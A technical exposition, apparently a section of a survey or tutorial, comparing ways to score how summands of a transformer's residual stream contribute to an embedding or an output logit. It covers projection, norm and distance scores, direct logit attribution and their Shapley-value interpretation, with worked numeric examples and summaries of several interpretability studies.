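Clipping makes the distance score zero both for a summand that opposes the total and for one that adds nothing. Projecting each summand onto the total keeps the difference. The projection score measures how far a summand reaches in the total's direction, and counts distance in the opposite direction as negative:

c_j = (z_j · y) / ‖y‖²

The scores add up to 1 because dot products distribute over addition:

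Σ_j c_j = (Σ_j z_j) · y / ‖y‖² = (y · y) / ‖y‖² = 1

Unlike the norm and distance scores, these need no rescaling to add up to 1.

In the running example, y = (3, 4) and its squared length is 25.

| Summand | Dot product with y | Projection score | Norm score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 = (6, 1) | 22 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| z_2 = (−5, 1) | −11 | −0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
| z_3 = (2, 2) | 14 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

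The order is now z_1, z_3, z_2, which matches neither of the other two rankings.

The projection score is a weighted average of the summand's share of each coordinate of the total. Each coordinate's weight is its fraction of the total's squared length, which is 9/25 for the first and 16/25 for the second. The first coordinate of z_1 is twice the total's, and its second is a quarter of the total's, so the score is 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.88.

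The score is also additive, so an analyst can score each head separately and add the results, or add the vectors first, and get the same answer. For example, if z_1 and z_2 come from the same token, their scores add to 0.88 − 0.44 = 0.44, and their sum (1, 2) also scores 11/25 = 0.44.

### Negative scores and scores above 1

If we subtract z_j and hold the other summands fixed, the remainder reaches 1 − c_j times as far in the direction of y as the total did. Without z_2 it reaches 1.44 times as far, or 7.2 instead of 5. A negative score thus means that the other summands together reach further in this direction than the total does. Removing a summand with a negative score always lengthens the total, because

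‖y − z_j‖² = ‖y‖² (1 − 2c_j) + ‖z_j‖²

By the same formula, removing a vector with a positive score can also lengthen the total if the vector is long and the score is small.

The dot product z_j · y equals the squared length of z_j plus its dot products with all the other summands, so the score is negative when those dot products sum to a negative number larger in magnitude than the squared length. For z_2, the total is 26 − 29 − 8 = −11. Each pair's dot product appears twice in the squared length of y, and the projection score gives one copy to each member of the pair. The Shapley value, applied to squared length, splits it the same way. Because both members get the same share, as z_1 and z_2 do with the −29, the score doesn't establish which of two opposing vectors cancelled the other.

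A score above 1 means that a summand extends further along y than y itself does, so the remaining scores must have a negative sum. For example, if we merge z_1 and z_3 into (8, 3), the merged vector scores 1.44 and z_2 scores −0.44. The signed projection also distinguishes 3y, which scores 3, from −y, which scores −1. The raw distance score could not distinguish them.

Researchers treat negative scores differently. In their removal tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone rank by absolute value, which would put −0.44 above 0.40. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for ranking neurons that excludes those whose average score is negative. Neither choice follows from the formula. A negative score means that a vector opposes one particular sum, which may help or harm the model's prediction.

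### What makes up a BERT embedding

Mickus and colleagues proposed this score in 2022 to measure the four terms of their BERT decomposition: the input embedding, attention, the feed-forward blocks and the biases. They apply the gains and scales of all later layer normalisations to each block's output before adding that output to its term. The bias term also includes the means that the normalisations subtract.

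They scored the terms at every layer of BERT-base on 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament. The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 at the last layer. The feed-forward term scores 0.4 or more in most layers. Attention's average score never exceeds 0.3, barely more than that of the biases. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and makes up as much as 23 per cent of the output embedding.

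Attention's share of the final sum understates what it does, though Mickus and colleagues fairly question whether anyone can explain transformers by studying attention alone if it accounts for only 30 per cent of an embedding. The feed-forward blocks compute their outputs from a stream that attention has already changed, but the decomposition counts those outputs entirely in the feed-forward term. Feed-forward outputs also pass through fewer normalisations, which the researchers think probably affects their size. Because the scores add up across layers, a term's share is a net figure, which can show little trace of what one layer writes and a later one removes.

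Their own experiments show that a larger share doesn't always make a term more useful. They predicted masked words from different combinations of terms, using BERT's own output matrix:

| Terms used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All four | 57.3% |
| Attention alone | 39.6% |
| Feed-forward alone | 1.4% |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.8% |
| All except biases | 32.5% |

The feed-forward term has the larger share, but alone it is nearly useless with this output matrix. The term still contains the information, since a newly trained classifier reached 53.8 per cent from it alone, against 49.3 from attention. On a different task, distinguishing word senses, attention alone did slightly better than the full embedding, with 66.7 per cent against 66.0.

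The bias term's share can also be misleadingly large. The term always lies in a space of about 50 dimensions, out of 768, and pushes embeddings towards the same region. A vector that is part of every sum tends to score well against every sum, even if it does little to distinguish one word from another. Leaving out the biases lowered performance by 25 percentage points with BERT's own output matrix, but by only 0.2 points with a newly trained classifier. BERT's output matrix depends on the biases, but they carry little information that the other terms lack.

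These shares come from one trained model, and the input and bias terms had much lower shares in two versions of BERT fine-tuned for other tasks. Mickus and Vázquez, who studied relative length and cosine separately, also found large differences among three Russian-to-English translation models that differed only in their random starting points. For example, the rank correlation between changes in the bias term's cosine and changes in translation quality was about 0.1 in one model and 0.4 in another.

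### Attention weight, length and direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the same formula for attention in decoder models and call the results contribution weights. Their review of earlier measures covers norms and distances but not the 2022 score. Their addition is to separate the attention weight from the vector it multiplies. Write ṽ_j for x_j W_V W_O, the vector that token j would send through the head at full weight, and o_i for the attention output. Then

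c_ij = α_ij × (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, ṽ_j)

The score is the product of the attention weight, the relative norm and the cosine with the output. For a given output, the product of the first two factors ranks tokens exactly as the norm score does, so only the cosine is new. Suppose z_1 has an attention weight of 0.5. Its full-weight vector, (12, 2), is 2.43 times as long as the output and has a cosine of 0.72 with it, so its score is 0.5 × 2.43 × 0.72, or about 0.88.

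To see which factors matter most, they calculated how much of the variation in the score each combination explains in LLaMA-3.1-8B. For all tokens except the first, on web text:

| Factors multiplied together | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 45% |
| Attention weight and relative norm | 58% |
| Attention weight and cosine | 83% |
| Relative norm and cosine | 2% |

The figures were similar on grade-school maths problems. Once the attention weight is known, direction helps explain the score more than length does. But the score is computed from these quantities, so this comparison describes why scores vary and can't show that they measure importance correctly.

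The researchers also call the three factors independent, which is loosely true in their data, where the correlations between the factors' logarithms run from −0.29 to 0.15. But the factors aren't mathematically independent, because the output o_i appears in two of them and itself depends on the attention weights. If we double z_1 and leave the other summands alone, the total becomes (9, 5) and the score rises from 0.88 to 1.11, rather than doubling to 1.76. We can use the formula to explain a score in a finished run, but we can't predict the score after a change in attention by adjusting one factor.

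### One head, the whole block, or the stream

The within-head version of contribution weights uses the head's own output as the total, so each head's scores add up to 1. The across-head version uses the combined output of all heads, so the scores add up to 1 over all heads and tokens together.

Suppose again that one head produces z_1 and z_3, and another produces only z_2. The first head's output is (8, 3).

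| Summand | Within-head score | Across-head score |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 (first head) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| z_3 (first head) | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| z_2 (second head) | 1.00 | −0.44 |

Both of z_2's scores are correct, but only the across-head score allows a comparison between heads.

Multiplying by the head's share of the block doesn't convert one version into the other. The first head's share is 1.44, and 0.70 × 1.44 is 1.01, not 0.88. The results differ because the first head's output, (8, 3), doesn't point in the same direction as the block's, (3, 4). The component of z_1 perpendicular to (8, 3) adds nothing to its projection onto (8, 3) but makes its projection onto (3, 4) smaller.

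Neither version includes the residual vector, and including it can change the signs of the scores. If the residual vector is (−6, 8), the stream after the addition is (−3, 12). Against this total, z_1 scores −0.04, z_2 scores 0.18, z_3 scores 0.12 and the residual vector scores 0.75. The projection of z_2 onto the attention output was negative, but its projection onto the resulting stream is positive.

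Wang and colleagues face the same choice with smaller summands. They want to find neurons that consistently contribute to one kind of task, such as writing code. In a feed-forward block, each neuron adds a fixed output vector scaled by its activation, so the block's output is exactly the sum of these scaled vectors. They split the attention output similarly, into one vector for each channel that enters the output matrix. They then project each neuron's vector onto the output of its own block rather than onto the full stream, which would mix the block's contribution with those of earlier layers.

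Their score divides by the length of the total and not by its square:

e_j = (z_j · y) / ‖y‖

These scores add up to the length of the block's output. In the running example, the scores are 4.4, −2.2 and 2.8, and the length is 5. Wang and colleagues prove that e_j is also the rate at which the total's length changes as we rescale z_j. Making z_1 one per cent longer therefore lengthens the total by about 0.044. The rate holds only for small changes. Using it to predict the effect of removing z_1 completely gives a remaining length of 0.6, but the vector that remains, (−3, 3), has length 4.24.

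For a single total, dividing by its length or by its squared length gives the same ranking. Averaging over many token positions can change the ranking, because Wang and colleagues' version gives more weight to positions where the block writes a long vector. Their version also makes layers hard to compare. In Qwen3-4B, the highest neuron scores, after an adjustment for how consistent they are, lie mostly in the later layers, so the researchers rank neurons only within a layer. Longer outputs in later layers could alone produce this pattern.

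### The part at right angles

Every summand consists of a part along y, which is c_j y, and a part at right angles to it. The projection score depends only on the first. The parts at right angles always add up to zero, because the parts along y already add up to the whole of y. In the example they are

(3.36, −2.52), (−3.68, 2.76) and (0.32, −0.24).

They have lengths 4.2, 4.6 and 0.4. The score leaves out 81 per cent of z_2's squared length.

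Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it excludes whatever the neurons cancel among themselves. But the parts at right angles to the sum add up to zero even when no two summands oppose each other. In the earlier example of a hundred mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, the sum has length 10. Each vector scores 0.01 and has 99 per cent of its squared length at right angles to the sum, yet the sum includes all of every vector. The right-angle parts disappear because we measure everything along one line, which isn't evidence that the model cancelled anything.

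A long summand can also score zero. The total (3, 4) is the sum of (−8, 6) and (11, −2). The first vector is twice as long as the total and perpendicular to it, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. Removing the first would leave (11, −2), which is more than twice as long as the original total and points in a very different direction. A score of zero means only that removing the summand doesn't change the total's component along its original direction.

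This creates a problem for finding layers that erase information. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a block erases the first coordinate by adding (−3, 0). The block's projection onto the new stream, (0, 4), is zero because the new stream has no component in the erased direction. If the block had erased only half the coordinate, by adding (−1.5, 0), it would have scored −0.12. Projecting onto the stream before the block gives −0.36 for complete erasure. Csordás and colleagues also compared each layer's output with the earlier stream, so their cosines could reveal erasure.

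### Small totals and large coordinates

Dividing by the total's squared length makes the scores unstable when the total is short. When z_3 is (−1, −1.9), the total is (0, 0.1) and the scores are 10, 10 and −19. When z_3 is (−1, −2.1), the total is (0, −0.1) and the scores are −10, −10 and 21. This small change in z_3 reverses the sign of every score.

Large scores are a problem mainly when an analyst combines scores from several totals. Cunningham and Muça Cirone rank a token by averaging its scores over all the later positions that can attend to it, so a few positions with very short outputs could dominate the average. The across-head version is probably safer than the within-head one, because one head's output can be very short even when the block's total output is long. Wang and colleagues' scores avoid this problem, since a projection can't be longer than the vector it comes from. In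 the two cases above, their scores are 1, 1 and −1.9, then −1, −1 and 2.1, so the signs still reverse.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) meets the same difficulty when it passes credit for an output back through a network. At each step it divides a component's credit among the components that fed it, in proportion to their signed contributions r_j. When these nearly cancel, the shares become very large, and over many steps a few paths can end up with far more credit than the output justifies. The paper's remedy is a minimum size for the denominator:

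D = sign(Σ_j r_j) × max(|Σ_j r_j|, β Σ_j |r_j|), with β = 0.8

No step can then amplify credit by more than 1/β, or 1.25 times. Below that limit the shares are unchanged. But the limit is strict, and it takes effect as soon as the smaller of the positive and negative totals exceeds a ninth of the larger in size. The running example is past that point. Its dot products are 22, −11 and 14, and their sizes add up to 47, so the denominator rises from 25 to 37.6. The shares become 0.59, −0.29 and 0.37, which add up to 0.66 when calculated without rounding. The remedy keeps the scores moderate, but the shares no longer always add up to 1, and their signs still reverse when the sign of the total does.

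Outlier coordinates are a problem even when the total is long. The average over coordinates is weighted by the squares of the total's coordinates, so one large coordinate can largely determine the score. In the earlier example with the total (1, 1, 1, 1, 20), the part that supplies the four small coordinates scores 4/404, or about 1 per cent, compared with 17 per cent under the distance score. If the total contains a massive activation, a summand's score can be almost entirely its share of that one coordinate.

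How much this matters depends partly on where in the model the analyst takes the total. Mickus and colleagues score BERT's terms after layer normalisation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the gains of this normalisation are small in the coordinates where feed-forward outputs are largest, which should reduce the influence of those coordinates. Cunningham and Muça Cirone score the attention output before any later normalisation, so their scores lack this correction. But Mao and colleagues traced massive activations to a feed-forward block, so the attention output may contain fewer of them than the full stream.

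## Scoring a summand by its signed projection onto an output logit

A summand's logit contribution, also called direct logit attribution, is its signed projection onto the direction the model uses to compute one output token's logit. The projection score instead uses the direction of the whole sum, whether or not that direction affects the model's prediction.

### From the stream to a logit

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream y and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Write U_t for the matrix's column for token t, g for the normalisation's learned gains and σ for the scale it divides by. If the normalisation only rescales and has no bias, the token's logit is

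logit_t = (g ⊙ y / σ) · U_t

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gains and the scale can move to the other side of the dot product, which gives a single readout direction u_t:

logit_t = y · u_t, with u_t = g ⊙ U_t / σ

Splitting y into its summands z_j then gives

logit_t = Σ_j z_j · u_t

Each term is one summand's logit contribution. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the stream's mean, but that step is linear, so it can be folded into u_t as well.

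Suppose u_t is (2, −1) in the running example. Then z_1 = (6, 1) contributes 12 − 1 = 11, z_2 = (−5, 1) contributes −10 − 1 = −11, and z_3 = (2, 2) contributes 4 − 2 = 2. These contributions add up to 2, the logit of the total (3, 4). Together z_1 and z_2 have a projection score of 0.44, but they contribute nothing to this logit because their sum, (1, 2), is perpendicular to u_t.

The sum is exact only while σ keeps its value from the actual run. If we remove z_2 and hold σ fixed, the logit rises from 2 to 13. But removing z_2 also lengthens the stream from 5 to 8.54, so if the normalisation divides by length, it would shrink the stream more, and the logit would be 13 × 5 / 8.54, or about 7.6.

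### One token or the difference between two

Softmax turns logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A single token's logit can therefore be a misleading target.

Suppose a rival token has the readout direction (2, −2). The three summands contribute 10, −12 and 0 to its logit, which is −2. To explain why the model prefers the original token, we subtract the rival's readout direction from the original one, which leaves (0, 1). The summands contribute 1, 1 and 2 to the logit difference, which is 4. The summand z_2 lowers the original token's logit by 11 but the rival's by 12, so it favours the original token. A negative logit contribution therefore doesn't always mean that a summand makes the token less likely.

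*Every Component Is a Lookup* uses this difference on tasks with a known wrong answer. Elsewhere it subtracts the average of all the unembedding columns from the token's own column, which removes any shift common to the whole vocabulary, so that a contribution reflects the token's probability rather than its raw logit. But the average weights every token equally, while the probability depends mostly on the few tokens with high logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) lists a related limitation of its own method, which attributes logits rather than probabilities and so misses components that work by suppression.

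The direction can also be chosen by running two candidate answers through the model separately and subtracting one final vector from the other, as Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) do in *Circuit Fingerprints*. They then take the change in each component's output between two prompts, such as one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy, and project it onto this direction. Anything a component writes equally on both prompts cancels out. They also claim that mapping the direction back into a head's own smaller space avoids noise that would arise in the residual stream, but this mapping can't change a dot product, because (zW) · d and z · (dWᵀ) are the same number.

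A reward model, which scores responses during the training of a language model, has only one direction to project onto, because it computes its single output number from one weight vector. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) expresses the reward as an exact sum by projecting each attention and feed-forward output onto that vector.

### Splitting the logit by source token

To find which words of a prompt raised a logit, an analyst has to split the logit into contributions from each source token. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, do this with a method called ALTI-Logit. In each layer l, they take the vector that position j sends to the final position through all the heads and compute its logit contribution, a_j^l.

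The simplest way to turn these into word scores is to credit a_j^l to the word at position j and add over the layers. But the stream at position j usually mixes several words, so ALTI-Logit uses the distance scores from ALTI to estimate what share m_js^(l−1) of that stream came from input token s. The token's score is

Σ_l Σ_j a_j^l m_js^(l−1)

In the researchers' illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word, "time". The earlier word "upon" makes up half of the first position's stream and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. Apart from biases, the token scores add up to attention's contribution to the logit. The method does not divide the feed-forward blocks' contributions among tokens.

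ALTI-Logit combines a signed score with a clipped one, which can hide cancellation. Suppose z_1, z_2 and z_3 come from three input tokens and sum to the stream vector (3, 4) at an earlier position. Attention then carries this vector unchanged to the final position, where it contributes 2 to the logit. The distance scores are 0.20, 0 and 0.80, so ALTI-Logit gives the tokens 0.4, 0 and 1.6. Their direct contributions are 11, −11 and 2. Both sets sum to 2, but only the direct contributions show that the first two tokens cancel. ALTI-Logit can give a token a negative score, but the sign comes from the position's effect on the logit, not from what the token added to that position.

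Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with pairs of words such as "has" and "have". They used grammatical rules to find the earlier word that should decide between the two, then checked how high each method ranked that word. Both the simple version and ALTI-Logit did better than methods based on gradients or erasing input words. The simple version and ALTI-Logit were similar overall, but ALTI-Logit did better on subject-verb agreement, where the deciding word can be far away.

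This supports the ranking of words, with some reservations. The test measures agreement with grammar, and a model could use a cue other than the noun. The researchers left out two sets of sentences because a word like "many" can indicate a plural as well as the noun does. The measure also depends only on the highest-ranked correct word, so it doesn't test whether the negative scores are right.

### Net, positive and absolute totals

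Logit contributions already have a unit, but researchers often want shares. They can divide by the net total, the positive total or the absolute total:

| Summand | Logit contribution | Share of net total (2) | Share of positive total (13) | Share of absolute total (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 11 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| z_2 | −11 | −5.5 | not counted | 0.46 |
| z_3 | 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

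The net total is the only one of these that equals the logit, but it can be close to zero or negative. The projection score divides by a squared length, which can also be close to zero but is never negative. With the lower limit that *Every Component Is a Lookup* uses, the denominator would be 19.2 instead of the net total of 2, and the shares would be 0.57, −0.57 and 0.10.

Shares of the net also depend on the choice of target. If the target is the difference between the token's logit and its rival's, the shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The net for a raw logit can be far below zero, even for a likely token. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports a typical value of about −78 for GPT-2's top choices.

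Oskin's September 2026 preprint measures how much the choice of total matters. Its main model, which Oskin trained from scratch, has the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Oskin divides the model into 46,080 components, each a feed-forward neuron or an attention channel, the same units that Wang and colleagues score. He leaves the token and position embeddings out of the sum and, as in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtracts the average unembedding column before projecting.

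He then ranks the components by contribution and counts how many it takes to reach 90 per cent of each total. For the absolute total, the count uses the sizes of the contributions. These are the medians over 115 predictions, to each of which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3:

| Total | Components needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| Net | 53 |
| Positive | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 23,971 |

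The counts differ so much because the contributions largely cancel. The negative contributions add up to a median of 20 times the net on this model, and seven times across eighteen models. Oskin's abstract compares the negative contributions with the mass "carrying" the prediction. That has to mean the net, because the positive contributions add up to more than the negative ones: eight times the net when the negative ones add up to seven.

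Twelve of the eighteen models come from other organisations, and they show the same gap. Some of the medians are:

| Model | 90 per cent of net | 90 per cent of absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 |

None of the twelve has more than 7 billion parameters, so the results don't establish what happens in much larger models.

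### Is the net total the right one?

Even without experiments, a good argument for the net total is that it stays the same however finely the analyst divides the model. If we merge z_1 and z_2, their combined contribution is 0, so the absolute total falls from 24 to 2 and the positive total falls from 13 to 2. The net total is 2 before and after.

The absolute total can also grow large even if components cancel only by chance. If 40,000 components each add or subtract 0.01 logits at random, their absolute total is 400, but their net is typically about 2 in either direction. A count against the absolute total would include most of this noise. OPT has the smallest gap of the twelve models and is the only one to use ReLU, an activation function that outputs exactly zero for every negative input. The other models use functions that usually output a small negative number for such inputs. A separate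 ReLU model that Oskin trained also had much less cancellation than its counterparts, so many of the cancelling terms may come from these small negative outputs.

But a short list of summands can reach most of the net total without accounting for the logit. In the running example, 90 per cent of the net is 1.8. z_1 ranks first by signed contribution and passes this mark alone with 11, so it appears to account for the whole logit. Yet z_2 cancels z_1 entirely, and the final value of 2 equals the contribution of z_3, which isn't on the list. If we merge z_1 and z_2, the list still has one member, but it is now z_3.

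Cancellation can also make the list shorter. If ten summands contribute 1 logit each, it takes nine of them to reach 90 per cent of the net. Adding an eleventh summand that contributes −9 lowers the net to 1, so any one of the same ten is then enough.

In Oskin's main model, if the negative contributions total 20 times the net, the positive ones total 21 times the net, and a list that reaches 0.9 times the net holds only about 4 per cent of the positive total. This estimate is rough because it uses medians, but it changes the meaning of the claim that 53 components carry 90 per cent of a prediction. Their contributions add up to 90 per cent of the final value, but most of the support for the token comes from components outside the list.

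The same arithmetic may explain why the count hardly depends on the threshold. In five models, lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 per cent reduced the count by 18 to 25 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent increased the count by 16 to 25 per cent. When terms are ranked from most positive to most negative, the running sum passes the net sum early and keeps climbing until it reaches the negative terms, so a small change in the threshold changes the count only slightly. Oskin instead argues that the remaining contributions nearly cancel, leaving little for a higher threshold to add.

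Oskin argues that the omitted components mostly move information between layers and keep the stream organised, and that removal and sufficiency experiments support the small sets. He also looked for components that specifically suppress a rival token, but the negative contributions to a losing token were no different from those to an unrelated one. This counts against the idea that the net total hides an organised opposing circuit.

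Oskin's evidence for what the omitted components do instead is weaker. For each layer, he fitted a linear map that predicts the layer's output from the stream it received. In his main model, the map accounts for 74 per cent of the output's length, or about 55 per cent of its squared length. A predictable output can still matter to the model's prediction. When he replaced the components' outputs with those the maps predicted, the model still produced the right token in about a quarter of cases.

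A count for one token also doesn't explain why that token won. Oskin compared pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different predictions. In six models, the losing token still had between 0.63 and 0.84 of the winner's net contribution, while a random token had none. The sixteen components that contributed most to the winner overlapped only partly with the sixteen that contributed most to the loser, so the winner's logit is not explained just by components that support any plausible word. Still, a logit difference is a better target for explaining why one word beat another.

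### What a direct contribution leaves out

A component's logit contribution measures only what the component itself writes in the readout direction. An early head may also change what a later head attends to, or supply the input that activates a later neuron, but any resulting change in the logit counts as the later component's contribution. In one prediction that Oskin traced, eighteen components were enough to produce the answer, but only one of them was necessary when the rest of the model was intact. That component, an attention channel near the bottom of the model, fed a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which fed another in the last layer.

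Saurez and colleagues try to include such effects by working backwards from the output. They start with each component's direct score, then divide a later component's importance among the earlier components that supplied its input, adding each share to that earlier component's score. The shares are signed, so they are unstable when the inputs nearly cancel. For simplicity, the researchers consider only the final token position and ignore normalisation.

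Early layers are also at a disadvantage because they mostly don't write in the coordinates that the unembedding matrix reads. In Oskin's 12-layer model, the stream doesn't begin to point towards the predicted token until layer 8. He also tested whether a component's output matched what a later component responds to. The correlation was −0.02 when he interpreted the output through the unembedding matrix and 0.28 when he used the later layer's own coordinates for both. A small logit contribution from an early component may therefore mean only that the analyst has read its output in the wrong coordinates.

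This favours late layers in any ranking. In eleven of the models from other organisations, between 55 and 93 per cent of the components on Oskin's short lists were in the last quarter of the layers, compared with the 25 per cent expected from an even spread. Nadaf found a similar concentration in two reward models with 8 billion parameters. For each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs of responses. Late components write the final score in these models, but the information that determines it may come from much earlier layers.

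## How the scores are related and what each does with cancellation

The norm, distance and projection scores rank the three vectors of the running example in three different orders. All three orders can come from the squared length of the total, depending on when we assume each vector is added to the sum.

### Added first or removed last

Suppose we build the total one summand at a time and record how much each step changes the squared length. A summand that arrives first raises it from zero to ‖z_j‖². A summand that arrives last, after all the others, changes it by

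‖y‖² − ‖y − z_j‖² = 2(z_j · y) − ‖z_j‖²

We lose the same amount if we remove the summand from the full sum. The average of the two values is z_j · y, the numerator of the projection score.

| Summand | Added first | Removed last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 = (6, 1) | 37 | 7 | 22 |
| z_2 = (−5, 1) | 26 | −48 | −11 |
| z_3 = (2, 2) | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Sum | 71 | −21 | 25 |

The added-first values always rank summands in the same order as the norm score, and the averages always rank them in the same order as the projection score. The removed-last values rank them z_3, z_1, z_2, which matches the distance score in this example. The two orders can differ in other examples because ALTI uses Manhattan length instead of squared length, and also clips and rescales.

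Only the averages add up to the squared length of the total, 25. This is 46 less than the sum of the summands' squared lengths, because the dot products between pairs are negative overall. The 46 is not subtracted in the sum of the added-first values, is subtracted twice in the sum of the removed-last values, and is subtracted once in the sum of the averages.

A summand's added-first and removed-last values differ by twice the size of its dot product with the sum of the others. For z_2, that dot product is −37, so the values differ by 74. If every summand were perpendicular to the sum of the others, the two columns would be identical, and the norm and projection scores would rank the summands the same way. When those two rankings disagree, at least one summand must reinforce or oppose the rest.

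Economists have the same problem when they divide income inequality among sources such as wages and capital. Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, point out that if we remove each source in turn and measure how far inequality falls, the results may not add up to total inequality. ALTI handles this by rescaling, while Chantreuil and Trannoy average each source's effect over different orders of adding the sources.

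### The average is a Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the change in the result when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the summands, and the result is the squared length of their sum.

Three summands have six possible orders. z_1 comes first in two of them, where it adds 37 to the squared length, and last in two, where it adds 7. In the order z_2, z_1, z_3, it reduces the squared length from 26 to 5, a change of −21. In the order z_3, z_1, z_2, it raises the squared length from 8 to 73, a change of 65. The average of 37, 37, 7, 7, −21 and 65 is 22, as in the table.

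This works for any number of summands because we can pair each order with its reverse. A summand that joins a group changes the squared length by its own squared length plus twice its dot product with each member. Any other summand z_k comes before z_j in exactly one of the two paired orders, so the average over the pair includes z_j · z_k exactly once. Every pair therefore gives

‖z_j‖² + Σ_{k≠j} z_j · z_k = z_j · y

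One dot product per summand gives the exact answer without going through every possible order of the summands. For a position in BERT-base with 1,464 summands, the number of possible orders has about 4,000 digits.

*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves the matching result for the variance of a sum. When the risk of an investment portfolio is divided among its assets, each asset's Shapley value is its covariance with the whole portfolio. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) gives the same formula. The proof uses only the symmetry of covariance and the fact that it distributes over addition, so it also holds for dot products. If each vector's coordinates have mean zero, as they do after GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean, the dot product is the covariance across coordinates multiplied by the number of coordinates.

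Shapley proved that his value is the only rule meeting four conditions. Two of them are that the values add up to the whole and that a player who never changes any group's result gets nothing. A nonzero summand can have a projection score of zero even though it always changes the squared length when it arrives first. In the earlier example, where (−8, 6) and (11, −2) add up to (3, 4), the vector (−8, 6) adds 100 to the squared length if it arrives first and subtracts 100 if it arrives last, and its score is the average of the two, which is zero.

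### Why squared length?

Shapley's conditions don't determine which quantity to divide, and dividing the total's length instead of its squared length would change the shares. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues work through a case that corresponds to three mutually perpendicular vectors of lengths 1, 2 and 3. The Shapley shares are 7, 29 and 64 per cent for squared length, and 12, 31 and 57 per cent for length. They prove that with two summands, squaring never makes the shares more equal, and they conjecture the same for any number of summands.

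Ordinary length also fails the merging test. If we merge the two longer vectors, the shortest one's share of the length rises from 12 to 15 per cent, while its share of squared length stays at 7 per cent. Neither Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues nor *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* reports a shortcut for calculating shares of ordinary length. Squared length is convenient because it splits into terms that each involve at most two summands.

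Another argument for the projection formula doesn't start from Shapley's conditions. As Chantreuil and Trannoy recount, Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, proposed six conditions for dividing inequality among income sources and showed that only one rule satisfies them all. Under that rule, each source's share is its covariance with total income divided by the variance of total income, whichever measure of inequality we use. If we treat people as coordinates and subtract mean incomes, this is the projection score.

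Chantreuil and Trannoy object that the shares should depend on the measure, because some measures respond more strongly to differences among the rich. In their example, two income sources each pay 1 to eight of ten people. The other two people get 100 and 892 from one source, and 484 and 508 from the other. The more unequal source accounts for 52 per cent of inequality by the Gini index, a standard measure, but 58 per cent by variance. (They print 59.9 per cent, but their incomes give 58.2.)

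Ferrando and colleagues similarly objected that squaring gives outlier coordinates too much weight. Shorrocks's conditions also treat all people alike. That is reasonable for incomes, but the coordinates of a residual stream aren't interchangeable, because the model multiplies them by different gains before using them. His result is therefore a weaker argument for the projection score in a transformer than for its counterpart in economics.

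### Merging two summands

Merging z_1 and z_2 into (1, 2) leaves their combined projection score at 0.44, but raises their distance score from 0.20 to 0.43 and lowers their norm score from 0.80 to 0.44.

Measured by squared length, the added-first values of z_1 and z_2 add up to 63, but the merged vector's value is 5. Their removed-last values add up to −41, but the merged vector's value is 17. Merging lowers the added-first total by 58 and raises the removed-last total by 58, so their average stays at 11. This change is twice the size of the dot product of z_1 and z_2, which is −29. If the two vectors reinforced each other, merging would raise the added-first total and lower the removed-last total.

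ALTI's clipping makes the effect of merging harder to predict. Suppose the total (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 4), another (3, 4) and (−3, −4). The first two vectors each get half of the distance score. If we merge them into (6, 8), the merged vector has a raw score of zero and the remaining vector has a raw score of −7. Both scores are zero after clipping, so normalizing them would mean dividing by zero.

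This matters whenever an analyst compares a whole block with a single head. Suppose z_1 and z_2 are the outputs of two heads in one attention block. Part of what the heads write cancels, so the norm score makes the block appear less important when we score it whole than when we add up its heads' scores. The distance score makes the block appear more important when we score it whole.

The projection score has no such discrepancy. The attention term that Mickus and colleagues scored in BERT-base combines 144 heads across 12 layers, and its score equals the sum of the scores those heads would get separately against the same total.

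Rankings can depend on the grouping even when the score is additive. With a score of 0.56, z_3 ranks below z_1 but above the vector formed by merging z_1 and z_2. Similarly, a block can rank below one of its own heads if the other heads' contributions oppose that head's. So it makes sense to compare heads with heads and blocks with blocks. If scores are clipped or replaced by their absolute values, the parts' scores may no longer add up to the score of the merged vector. The absolute scores of z_1 and z_2 add up to 1.32, three times the score of the merged vector.

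### Additive scores and the choice of direction

A score respects merging if, for a fixed total, the score of a + b is always the score of a plus the score of b. If such a score is also continuous in the vector, it must be linear, so scaling a vector scales its score by the same factor.

Every linear score is a dot product with some direction. To find that direction, score a vector that has 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else, and call the result w_k for coordinate k. Any vector z is a sum of such vectors multiplied by its coordinates, so its score is

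s(z) = Σ_k z_k w_k = z · w

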